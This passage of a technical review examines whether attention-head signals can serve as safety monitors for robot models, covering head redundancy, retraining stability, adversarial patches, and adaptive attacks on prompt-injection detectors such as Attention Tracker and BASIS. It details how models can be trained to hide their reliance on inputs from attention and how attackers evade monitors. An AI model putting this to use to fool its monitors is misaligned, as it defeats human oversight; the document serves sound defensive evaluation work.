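They then removed heads cumulatively from each whole model, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance noticeably suffered, but beyond that it dropped sharply. Most heads can therefore be removed individually, but not all together. Some layers also need several heads. Keeping only the best head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

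In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained a gate for each head to learn which heads a translation model could do without. They removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part that processes the source sentence and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be removed were specialised, often with a recognisable linguistic role. This gives some support for monitoring a head with a clear function, though it doesn't rule out that another head can perform the same function.

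### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name in a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three of the model's 144 heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences about unrelated people, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

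Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads. In the intact model, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly followed "John". They also found two heads that attend to "Mary" but lower its score, so heads with similar attention can have opposite effects.

Attention doesn't show whether a backup head is active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined a backup head that gives the correct name an attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the model's preference for that name. After the name-mover heads were removed, the same head added 0.21.

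In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed the backup heads copying names in more varied text, with the name movers still in place. Different wording alone may therefore change which heads copy names, so this effect could matter in a working robot, even though nobody removes its heads.

### How much do other parts compensate?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When one attention layer was disabled, a later one often contributed more to the answer. The late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the score of the most likely word, but they lowered it less after the attention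 layer was disabled. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is the model's score for the correct next word and DE is the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

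Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after a head was removed. Part of the effect occurs without a backup head, because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Across many layers, this rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains much of the rest differently. It argues that some parts of the intact model already work against the answer, and that their opposition weakens when the head they oppose is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this kind of opposition in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. A head can therefore attend to the bowl as usual while the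 next layer cancels some of its contribution.

Compensation may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the same kind of sentence about two people. They disabled enough retrieval heads, which find and copy information from the input, to remove 0.5 from the score difference between the two names. The smallest model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest recovered only about 0.12.

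The larger models still had backups, but more heads shared the work. One head accounted for 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 heads in the largest. A monitor of a large model might therefore have to follow dozens of heads to see which ones have taken over. These results come from one simple language task, so the figures could be quite different for a robot.

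### A monitor with three heads

Suppose a monitor averages the attention that heads A, B and C give to the bowl, and stops the robot when the average falls below 0.40.

| Situation | A | B | C | Average | Robot without the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Succeeds | Correct silence |
| Other heads take over from A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | Succeeds | False stop |
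| A later layer fails | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails | Missed failure |
| A fails and nothing replaces it | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | Fails | Missed failure |

When other heads take over from A and B, the robot can still reach the bowl, but the monitor is still reading A and B, so it stops the robot. When a later layer fails, all three heads look normal. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports a similar result for π0.5, where blocking one route inside the model changed its success rate far more than its attention.

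Redundancy also makes it harder to test whether a head matters by removing it. If engineers remove A and the robot still succeeds, A may have been idle, or another head may have replaced it. To tell these apart, they can measure A's contribution in the intact model, or remove A while holding the likely backups at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues used the second method in their largest model, removing heads that contributed 0.85 to the score difference. It fell by 0.58 when the backups could respond and by 0.88 when they could not.

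Another option is to remove heads in groups, but there are many possible groups. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

A head that contributes nothing to the model's output can still be a good predictor if its attention correlates with that of the heads that do contribute. But the signal then depends on that correlation continuing, and training the model for its task may do nothing to maintain it.

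### When accuracy survives but explanations change

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, tested a more drastic change by removing up to 16 whole attention layers from five language models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with the layers that changed their input least. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. He et al. (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, attribute such redundancy partly to the small size of what attention layers add to their input.

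Tropeano and colleagues also measured whether explanations from LIME and a similar method remained faithful. The table shows LIME's results on yes/no questions about a passage (higher comprehensiveness is better).

| Layers removed | Llama-2: accuracy | Llama-2: comprehensiveness | Llama-3: accuracy | Llama-3: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0.282 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 0.267 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
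| 4 | 77.9% | 0.294 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 0.112 | 82.3% | 0.336 |
| 12 | 74.7% | 0.076 | 80.0% | 0.333 |
| 16 | 64.6% | −0.004 | 80.7% | 0.373 |

Llama-2 was almost as accurate without eight of its layers, but its comprehensiveness fell by 60%. Llama-3's score collapsed after one layer was removed and largely recovered after three more were removed, which is strange enough that the experiment needs repeating. Lower confidence can reduce comprehensiveness by itself, so worse explanations may not account for all of the decline.

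Confidence calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, also tended to worsen in Mistral and the Llama models, but it improved in Qwen on sentiment tasks. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) likewise reports that naive head pruning can harm calibration, although combining several differently pruned versions of a model avoided the problem.

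The explanations matched the words that people had marked as relevant about as well as before, so someone checking them by eye would probably not have noticed the change. Tropeano and colleagues did not test attention signals, but their results are a good reason not to approve a monitor for a pruned model just because the model remains accurate. Pruning could even remove the layer that the monitor reads.

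### Do the chosen heads survive an update?

Further training on text seems to leave many specialised heads in place. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) scored every head on how often it retrieves information from the input. The scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions, but below 0.1 between model families. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that heads associated with particular tasks also largely overlap between base models and versions trained to follow instructions.

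A high overlap can still be too low for a small monitor. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), 24 of the top 30 retrieval heads were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens of additional training. If a monitor used three of the original 30, chosen at random, the chance that all three stayed would be

$$\frac{24}{30}\times\frac{23}{29}\times\frac{22}{28} \approx 0.50$$

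The actual odds are probably better, because designers choose the strongest heads and a head that drops to 31st place may still work. After this early shift, the overlap between successive stages stayed above 93%.

New heads can also appear. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports on small models that kept all their retrieval heads through additional training, while the average number rose from four to seven. A monitor set up before that training would still have its four heads but would miss the three new ones. Training a model to control a robot could change the set of heads more than further training on text.

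Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, appears milder than removing layers. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found generally minor effects on confidence calibration at 4 and 8 bits. But Gupta and colleagues show that a small effect on the output can accompany a larger effect on the heads. When they quantised ten retrieval heads in their smallest model with a deliberately crude method, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, while the score difference fell by only 0.54. With a better method, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. A normal output is therefore weaker evidence of undamaged heads in a small model than in a large one.

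A new training run changes more. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small language models that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity (where 1 means identical patterns) was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell as prompts grew longer, even though the longest had only 50 tokens.

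Using AdamW, a training algorithm that keeps a model's parameters from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more similar across runs with almost no effect on performance. But even when a head has an exact match in a retrained model, the match can have a different number, so someone has to find the new counterpart of "head 3 of layer 12" before a monitor can rely on it.

Bali and colleagues found hidden states more stable than attention heads, but that stability may not carry over to probes. Their measure of hidden-state similarity ignores rotations, but a probe reads fixed directions. A probe trained on an old model could therefore fail on a new one whose hidden states count as nearly identical.

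### Would reading more heads help?

Averaging more heads reduces noise, but only as far as the heads vary independently. If each of n heads has a standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If each head's reading has a standard deviation of σ = 0.10 and any two heads have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging three heads reduces the standard deviation to 0.082, and averaging thirty reduces it only to 0.072. Thirty independent heads would reduce it to 0.018. Bali and colleagues found that heads within early and late layers resemble each other most, so three heads from one such layer may be little better than one. Heads in the middle layers are more distinct but also the least stable across training runs.

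A monitor can count how many heads fall below the threshold instead of averaging them. If each of three heads independently falls below it in 5% of successful runs, a monitor that stops the run when any one head does so will stop 14% of those runs. Requiring two of the three cuts this to 0.7%, but the monitor then misses the failure in which only head A falls below the threshold.

AttnDA learns a separate weight for every head, which avoids picking a few in advance, but it requires labelled examples, and the best weights can differ greatly between datasets. A less demanding option is to add only the likely backups. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified known backup heads from attention patterns alone with an AUROC of 0.96. The monitor would then cover more of the heads that might take over, but it would need their contributions as well as their attention weights to detect which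 ones had.

Extra heads also take time. KNOWS has an average of 0.7 milliseconds to spare per step, and recomputing its one head takes 0.8. If a second head took as long as the first, the average step would miss the deadline. Computing heads from the same layer together should take less time, but those heads may add the least new information.

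## Can the attention signal be deceived, and how should that be tested?

Attention heads can mislead a monitor by accident when other heads take over their function. A developer can also deliberately train a model so that its attention doesn't show what it relies on, and an outsider can divert the model's attention by placing something in the camera's view or in a document. A team can make attention misleading unintentionally by adjusting a model until its attention looks right.

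### Training a model to hide what it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers that depend on certain words but give them almost no attention. They chose tasks where they knew which words mattered. One model classified biographies as being about a man or a woman, using labels based only on the pronouns. During training, they added a penalty that grew with the share of attention on the words that mattered.

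The next table shows BERT's results in per cent. Attention is the highest share that any head gave to the chosen words. The second column gives the accuracy of a model trained without those words.

| Task (chosen words) | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy | Normal training: attention | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman (pronouns) | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
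| Surgeon or other physician (gendered words) | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence (the review) | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |
| Reference letters (rank and percentile) | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

BERT still classified 90.7% of film reviews correctly while giving the review text almost no attention. Checking each attention head separately would not have exposed its reliance on the review, because training penalized whichever head gave the review's words the most attention.

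The models got around the penalty in different ways. In a BiLSTM, the vectors of neighbouring words already contained the information before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model can't mix information between words before the attention layer. It instead learned much longer vectors for the chosen words, which offset their low attention weights. A monitor that recorded vector lengths could detect this change but not the mixing in the BiLSTM.

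Hiding a model's reliance on certain words from the attention signal sometimes worsens its performance. The BiLSTM's accuracy on film reviews fell from 76.9% to about 61%. In English–German translation, reducing attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6.

The manipulated weights also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted words from the surgeon task and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the normal BiLSTM's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the normal ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also hid the influence of gender but scored only 1.00, because its attention usually concentrated on one uninformative word.

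Gendered words raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by only about three percentage points, so many individual predictions may not have depended on them. But the model did use gender, and the students saw no sign of it.

This kind of deception requires control over training, so the risk comes from a model's supplier. A buyer can check for it by swapping the pronouns and seeing whether the answer changes, without looking at attention.

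### Small patches that capture attention

Someone who can't change the model may still be able to change its input. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) put one small computer-designed patch in the corner of each image and measured how often classifiers still labeled the image correctly. Some patches were designed only to cause errors, and others also to attract the model's attention.

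| Model | Share of image covered | Accuracy without patch | Patch designed to cause errors | Patch also designed to attract attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet50 (no attention) | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |

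The general reason is how attention compares queries with keys. In these models, the queries tend to resemble each other, as do the keys, but the two groups are far apart. If one patch's key moves toward the queries, it becomes the best match for nearly all of them. Softmax then magnifies the advantage. In an image with 196 patches, if one patch scores 8 higher than the other 195, which all have equal scores, it gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 195) = 94% of the attention.

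The damage can spread well beyond the patch. In one version of DETR, a model that locates objects, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut average precision from 54.4 to 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues excluded objects mostly covered by the patch from the evaluation, so the model was missing objects elsewhere in the scene.

They had full access to the models and edited the images digitally, which is easier than fooling a real camera. They also note that a patch in the centre might have hurt ResNet50 more. Even so, the results show that a robustness test can be too weak if it doesn't target attention. On larger images, ViT-B was about seven times as accurate under the standard test as under the test that targeted attention (13.2% against 1.9%).

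### Disturbances in front of a robot

Robot models have the same weakness. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that patches of random noise left OpenVLA's attention largely stable, while optimised patches drew it away from the robot arm and the relevant objects. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that optimised patches made OpenVLA fail every task, compared with failure rates of 36% to 76% under random patches. Attention repeatedly collapsed onto the patch during a run. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern, which it describes as attention getting stuck.

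Testing a monitor only with random noise would therefore reveal little about the worst case. Robots also often failed when the random patches were present. If attention stayed stable in those runs, an attention monitor would have missed the failures.

A patch that captures attention should be easier to detect, at least for a monitor like OGAM that tracks the share of attention on the named objects. But high attention on one spot is not enough to signal an attack, because, as *RECLAIM* (2026) points out, the gripper and the object it is moving also attract attention. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence that compares the camera image with readings from the robot's joint sensors, which a patch can't change directly.

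Deceiving the attention signal is more dangerous with KNOWS because it stops protecting the object that attracts the most attention for its size. If a pattern on a glass attracted enough of the monitored head's attention, the filter would stop protecting the glass. The patch studies mostly examined OpenVLA, so they don't show whether such a pattern would work on the head that KNOWS reads in π0.5.

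Disturbances can arise without an attacker or a specially designed pattern. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for the most harmful object rotations, lighting, and positions of everyday images, such as barcodes, on the table. OpenVLA normally failed 23.5% of its tasks. Random lighting raised this to an average of 38%, and the worst lighting they found raised it to 63%. For object rotations, the failure rate was 56% on average with random rotations and 83% with the worst ones found. The study didn't measure attention, but it shows how much random testing can underestimate failures.

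### When attention becomes a training target

Some defences train the model's attention. *VLAGuard* fine-tunes a robot model to control where it attends and how its attention moves during a run. This may make the robot more reliable, but it could make an attention-based monitor less reliable. OGAM, for example, stops a robot when its attention differs from that in a successful run. A model trained to reproduce the successful pattern might also produce it in runs that fail.

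Experiments by Pruthi and colleagues suggest that weak training pressure would be enough to do this. On most tasks, a penalty at a tenth of full strength removed nearly all attention from the chosen words. But they applied the penalty deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

They also selected among the versions saved during training, keeping the one with the least attention on the chosen words, provided its accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. A robotics team does something similar when it keeps the version of a model that triggers the fewest alarms. That version may fail less often, or its failures may be ones the monitor can't detect.

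### Why a perfect AUROC is not enough

The strongest evidence that outsiders can evade an attention monitor comes from software agents. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* found that Attention Tracker missed 69% of attacks on one benchmark despite an AUROC of 1.00. Attention Tracker made no errors on the other benchmark, but PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, flagged 89% of the clean texts there despite an AUROC of 0.92.

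None of these attacks accounted for how the detectors work. When the researchers designed attacks with knowledge of Attention Tracker, it missed most or all of them, and the missed attacks still controlled the model's answers.

### Defences that held up better

Three other attention-based defences report much better results in adaptive tests, which use inputs designed with knowledge of the detector.

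*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the passage that caused a bad answer after someone has noticed the answer. It scores each passage by its five most-attended tokens, averaged over random subsets of the text. In an adaptive test, the researchers optimised passages to control the answer while drawing little attention. The passages still controlled the answer at least 94% of the time, and AttnTrace identified the responsible passage every time.

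When an attack was split into four pieces, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the malicious text by returning five passages. Returning ten passages raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of those passages were not malicious.

AttnTrace has an easier task than an alarm, because it ranks passages in a text that someone already suspects and so can't raise a false alarm on a clean one. The optimised test also used only one model and one dataset, and it minimised a simpler quantity than the score AttnTrace uses.

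*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes planted commands from a text before the main model reads it. It tells a language model to follow any instructions in the text, then deletes the stretch that receives the most attention from the first word of the response. A command that works well should therefore be easy to find. In six adaptive tests, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, compared with 35% to 82% without the defence.

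But the search had trouble finding text that both controlled the model and drew little attention. Even with no defence, the two optimised adaptive attacks succeeded only 62% of the time, while an optimised attack not adapted to PISanitizer reached 96%. PISanitizer's good result may therefore be partly due to weaker attacks. These tests, too, used one model and one dataset.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention from all heads to estimate whether a text contains a planted command and whether the model will obey it. It rejects the text only if both seem likely. In ordinary tests, it caught 94.0% of the attacks that the model would have obeyed. In the hardest adaptive test, where attackers had access to the detector's scores, this fell to 73.3%.

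The share of all attacks that got through rose much more, from 0.6% to 24.0%. Most of this increase came from the attacks being better at controlling the model:

$$0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.006, \qquad 0.90 \times 0.267 = 0.24$$

The model obeyed 10% of the ordinary attacks and 90% of the adaptive ones, and the detector missed 6% and 26.7% of those, respectively. Both rates matter to a user, but only the miss rate measures how much worse the detector itself got.

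BASIS blocked every attack that succeeded in the other three adaptive tests. Each test had only 50 attacks, on one model and one task. The 73.3% is 33 of 45 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 84%.

The tests were not equally strong. Qin and colleagues' test is the most informative of the three because it targeted the scores that BASIS uses and found a real weakness. The good results for AttnTrace and PISanitizer are weaker evidence, because the search used to attack them may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defences. Yet a similar search defeated Attention Tracker, so these two defences may well be harder to fool. This may be because they use many more attention heads than Attention Tracker does, but the tests also used different models.

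Outsiders tested Attention Tracker, while the designers of the other three tested their own work. An independent team would need to attack all four on the same model, with the same number of attempts, before anyone could rank them.

### A test programme for a robot monitor

A test programme should begin with a threat model, a written statement of who or what could mislead the monitor and what they can change, and should then test each threat separately.

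| Source of the problem | What changes | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier who controls training | The model | Remove or swap objects and check whether the movement changes |
| Person with access to the scene or documents | The input | Search for harmful inputs with knowledge of the monitor |
| Normal operation | Lighting, view, objects or robot hardware | Search for the worst realistic conditions |
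| Developers improving the model | The model and its attention | Use tests that played no part in training or in choosing the version |

Evaluators should know which attention heads the monitor uses, its formula and its threshold, and should not belong to the team that built it. They should report how many attempts they made and whether their inputs caused failures with the monitor switched off. Running the same search for deceptive inputs against a deliberately weak monitor also helps, because a search that can't defeat the weak monitor provides little evidence that the real one is hard to deceive.

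The tests need physical disturbances as well as edited images. Camera angle, distance and lighting can weaken a printed pattern, and a real obstruction can cause failures that testers wouldn't think to simulate by editing an image. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven robot models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs but only 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the view was the worst disturbance. The models kept an average of 33% of their normal success rate under it, compared with 48% when the robot's movements were delayed and 78% when distracting objects were added.

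Other benchmarks offer more test conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers seven kinds of change, including camera position, sensor noise and the robot's starting pose. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 and also applies them all at once. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) notes that robustness studies have focused more on images and instructions than on faults in the robot's body. A stiff joint could be especially hard for an attention monitor to detect, since the model may attend to the right object while the arm fails to reach it.

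These benchmarks measure whether the robot succeeds. To test a monitor, engineers must also record whether it raised an alarm in each run. They should set the alarm threshold before testing and report missed failures and false stops separately for each disturbance, because an average can hide a disturbance whose failures the monitor always misses. False stops matter too, since someone could use a patch just to keep a robot from working.

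The number of failed runs limits what a test can show. If a monitor misses none of n failures, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

OGAM caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but with so few failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures with none missed. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of failure tested, and an attacker would look for a different kind.

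The model needs a new test after every change, including changes meant to make it safer. Replaying the old harmful inputs is not enough, because they were optimised for the old model. Liu and colleagues made robot models more robust by training them on the worst conditions they had found, but only a new search can show whether the retrained models still fail as badly under other conditions. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) keeps some disturbances out of training and uses them only for evaluation. A monitor also needs to be evaluated on disturbances kept out of its training. Once a team has used a reserved test to improve the model or the monitor, the team needs a new test.

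## What evidence would justify letting attention carry a safety decision?

A monitor might stop a robot arm when attention leaves the object named in its instruction. A test on held-out data can measure how often the monitor misses failures, but safety engineers must decide beforehand how many misses are acceptable, based on the harm they want to prevent. They identify a hazard (a potential source of harm), derive a requirement from it and choose a test that the system could fail.

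### From a hazard to a test

The hazard is that the arm reaches for the wrong object. A run can fail without this happening, for example when the arm freezes at the start. All 87 of OpenVLA's runs with unfamiliar instructions failed, but Darwish and colleagues found unrequested hazards in only 13 of them. The arm tipped over a wine bottle three times, dropped a bowl from a height and left a stove on. The detection rates for their monitor, OGAM, count failed runs of every kind, so we can't tell from them how many hazardous events it would prevent.

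If the arm reaches for the wrong object in one run out of 1,000, and the people responsible for it accept one unstopped error in 100,000 runs, the monitor has to stop the arm in time in at least 99% of the runs where it makes this error.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The software reports the share of attention that the model really gives the named object | Compare it with weights from the plain, slow attention code |
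| The arm halts before touching the wrong object in at least 99% of wrong-object runs | Observe at least 299 such runs with no miss |
| The monitor interrupts at most 1 in 1,000 good runs | Complete at least 2,995 good runs with no false stop |
| Stopping leaves the arm in a safe state | Trigger stops at every stage of the task, including while the arm holds something |
| All of this holds in the conditions of use | Repeat the tests with other wording, lighting and object positions, and with scenes designed to deceive the monitor |

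The second requirement can fail even if the threshold is perfect. If attention stays on the named object in 3% of wrong-object runs, the monitor can catch at most 97% of them, short of the required 99%. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in π0.5, which could attend to an object in its new position while the arm went to the old one.

A late stop should also count as a miss. OGAM ignores the first two seconds of a run and then waits for three seconds of deviation, so it can't stop the arm until five seconds into the run. If the arm reaches the wrong object after four seconds, OGAM is too late to prevent it. OGAM's published detection rates count any stop within the 20-second run as a detection, even if the arm has already knocked something over.

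### How many failures does the test need?

OGAM detected all 11 failures of π0.5, but at the 95% confidence level this supports a detection rate of only about 76% or higher. It detected 58 of 67 failures of OpenVLA, which supports a rate of about 78% or higher. The 100% result is slightly weaker evidence than the 87% result because it comes from about a sixth as many failures.

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a team would need 2,995 failures with no miss, compared with 299 for a limit of 1%. For the 1% limit, it needs 473 failures if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. But it has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test starts. If it plans for 299 failures, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473, a monitor whose true miss rate is 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

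These figures also assume that failures are independent. OGAM's simulator is deterministic, so 299 runs with the same instruction and scene would all give the same result and count as one trial. Even different instructions can fail for the same reason, such as a shared unfamiliar word for "bowl".

If the arm goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, collecting 299 natural failures takes about 299,000 runs, or 69 days of continuous operation at 20 seconds each. Showing that the arm and monitor together have fewer than one unstopped event in 100,000 runs takes about as many runs, so testing the monitor separately saves time only if engineers provoke failures. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of ten kinds of failure, they would need 2,990 failures.

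### How many alarms would be real?

The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false-stop rate f and how common failures are (π):

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

On π0.5, OGAM stopped 4.2% of successful runs. If one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor catches every failure, 1,000 runs produce one real alarm and about 42 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real. An operator who sees that many false alarms may well start to ignore them.

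For half of the alarms to be real, the false-stop rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Achieving that rate is harder than proving it, because a threshold that stops fewer good runs usually also misses more failures. The proof would need 2,995 successful runs, which are plentiful and would take less than 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

OGAM sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which aims for a chosen false-stop rate. For each of n successful runs, the method finds the lowest threshold that would have let the run finish. It sorts these n scores from low to high and uses the one at position

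$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the target false-stop rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 119 successes and a target of 5%, k is 114.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 119 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 120 positions among theirs. Six of those positions, or 5%, are above the 114th score. This holds for any signal, however uninformative. OGAM's five false stops in 119 successes therefore mostly result from how Darwish and colleagues set the threshold, and they provide little evidence about attention.

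A target of 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer runs, k is larger than n, so no score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The version of OGAM with this guarantee had as few as 38 runs for calibration. With 38 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the expected false-stop rate is 2.6%. But one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold with a true false-stop rate above 7.6%.

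Conformal calibration on successful runs can't limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation doesn't use any failed runs. Suppose the monitor stops the robot when the score exceeds 2. If failed runs score around 5, the monitor catches them all. If they score around 1, because the model attends to the right object while the gripper misses it, the monitor catches none. The guarantee about false stops is the same in both cases.

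To limit misses, a team can apply the same method to failed runs and set the threshold at or below their lowest score. With 99 failures, this gives an expected miss rate of at most 1%. With 299, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Both figures assume that future failures resemble the recorded ones. The two limits may conflict. If, for example, catching enough failures requires a threshold below 1.5 and avoiding enough false alarms requires one above 2, the signal isn't good enough for the task.

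### Measuring safety and availability together

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. Another checks whether the image resembles the training images in properties such as brightness. The third compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections. An attention monitor would belong with the third kind, because it reads the model's internal state.

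The study reports three metrics, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share the network gets right but the monitor rejects. The first two add up to the network's error rate, which was 20.2% on 2,212 synthetic test images. The last two columns of the table follow from these metrics, and all figures are percentages.

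| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23 | 21 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20 | 19 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20 | 11 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48 | 41 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 31% of images unnecessarily. Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the errors, so together they did only slightly better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two monitors, which are supposed to reject unsuitable images even when the network gets them right. The internal monitor did best by this measure, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 11% of images.

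The internal monitor did much worse on damaged images. Under the strongest random noise, the network got 81.6% of images wrong. The monitor rejected only 6% of these but 46% of the images the network got right, probably because it checks only runways the network has detected and so has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely. The image monitor rejected every noisy image, which is safe but leaves the aircraft without a runway detector. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

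In OGAM's results, which cover 130 runs per model, OpenVLA with the monitor had a residual hazard of 6.9% (counting every failure as hazardous) and completed 60 tasks, while π0.5 without a monitor failed in 8.5% of runs and completed 119. Replacing OpenVLA with π0.5 would have reduced failures almost as much as monitoring it, with far more tasks completed.

### What do safety standards require?

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a machine before it injures someone. The second edition, IEC (2010), is still in force. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027. For the third edition, IEC (2026) lists a clarification in part 1 of how the scope covers artificial intelligence, and new requirements in part 2 on diagnostic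 functions and on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both a system and its safeguard.

The new edition sorts AI into classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for class III in 2024. Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III.

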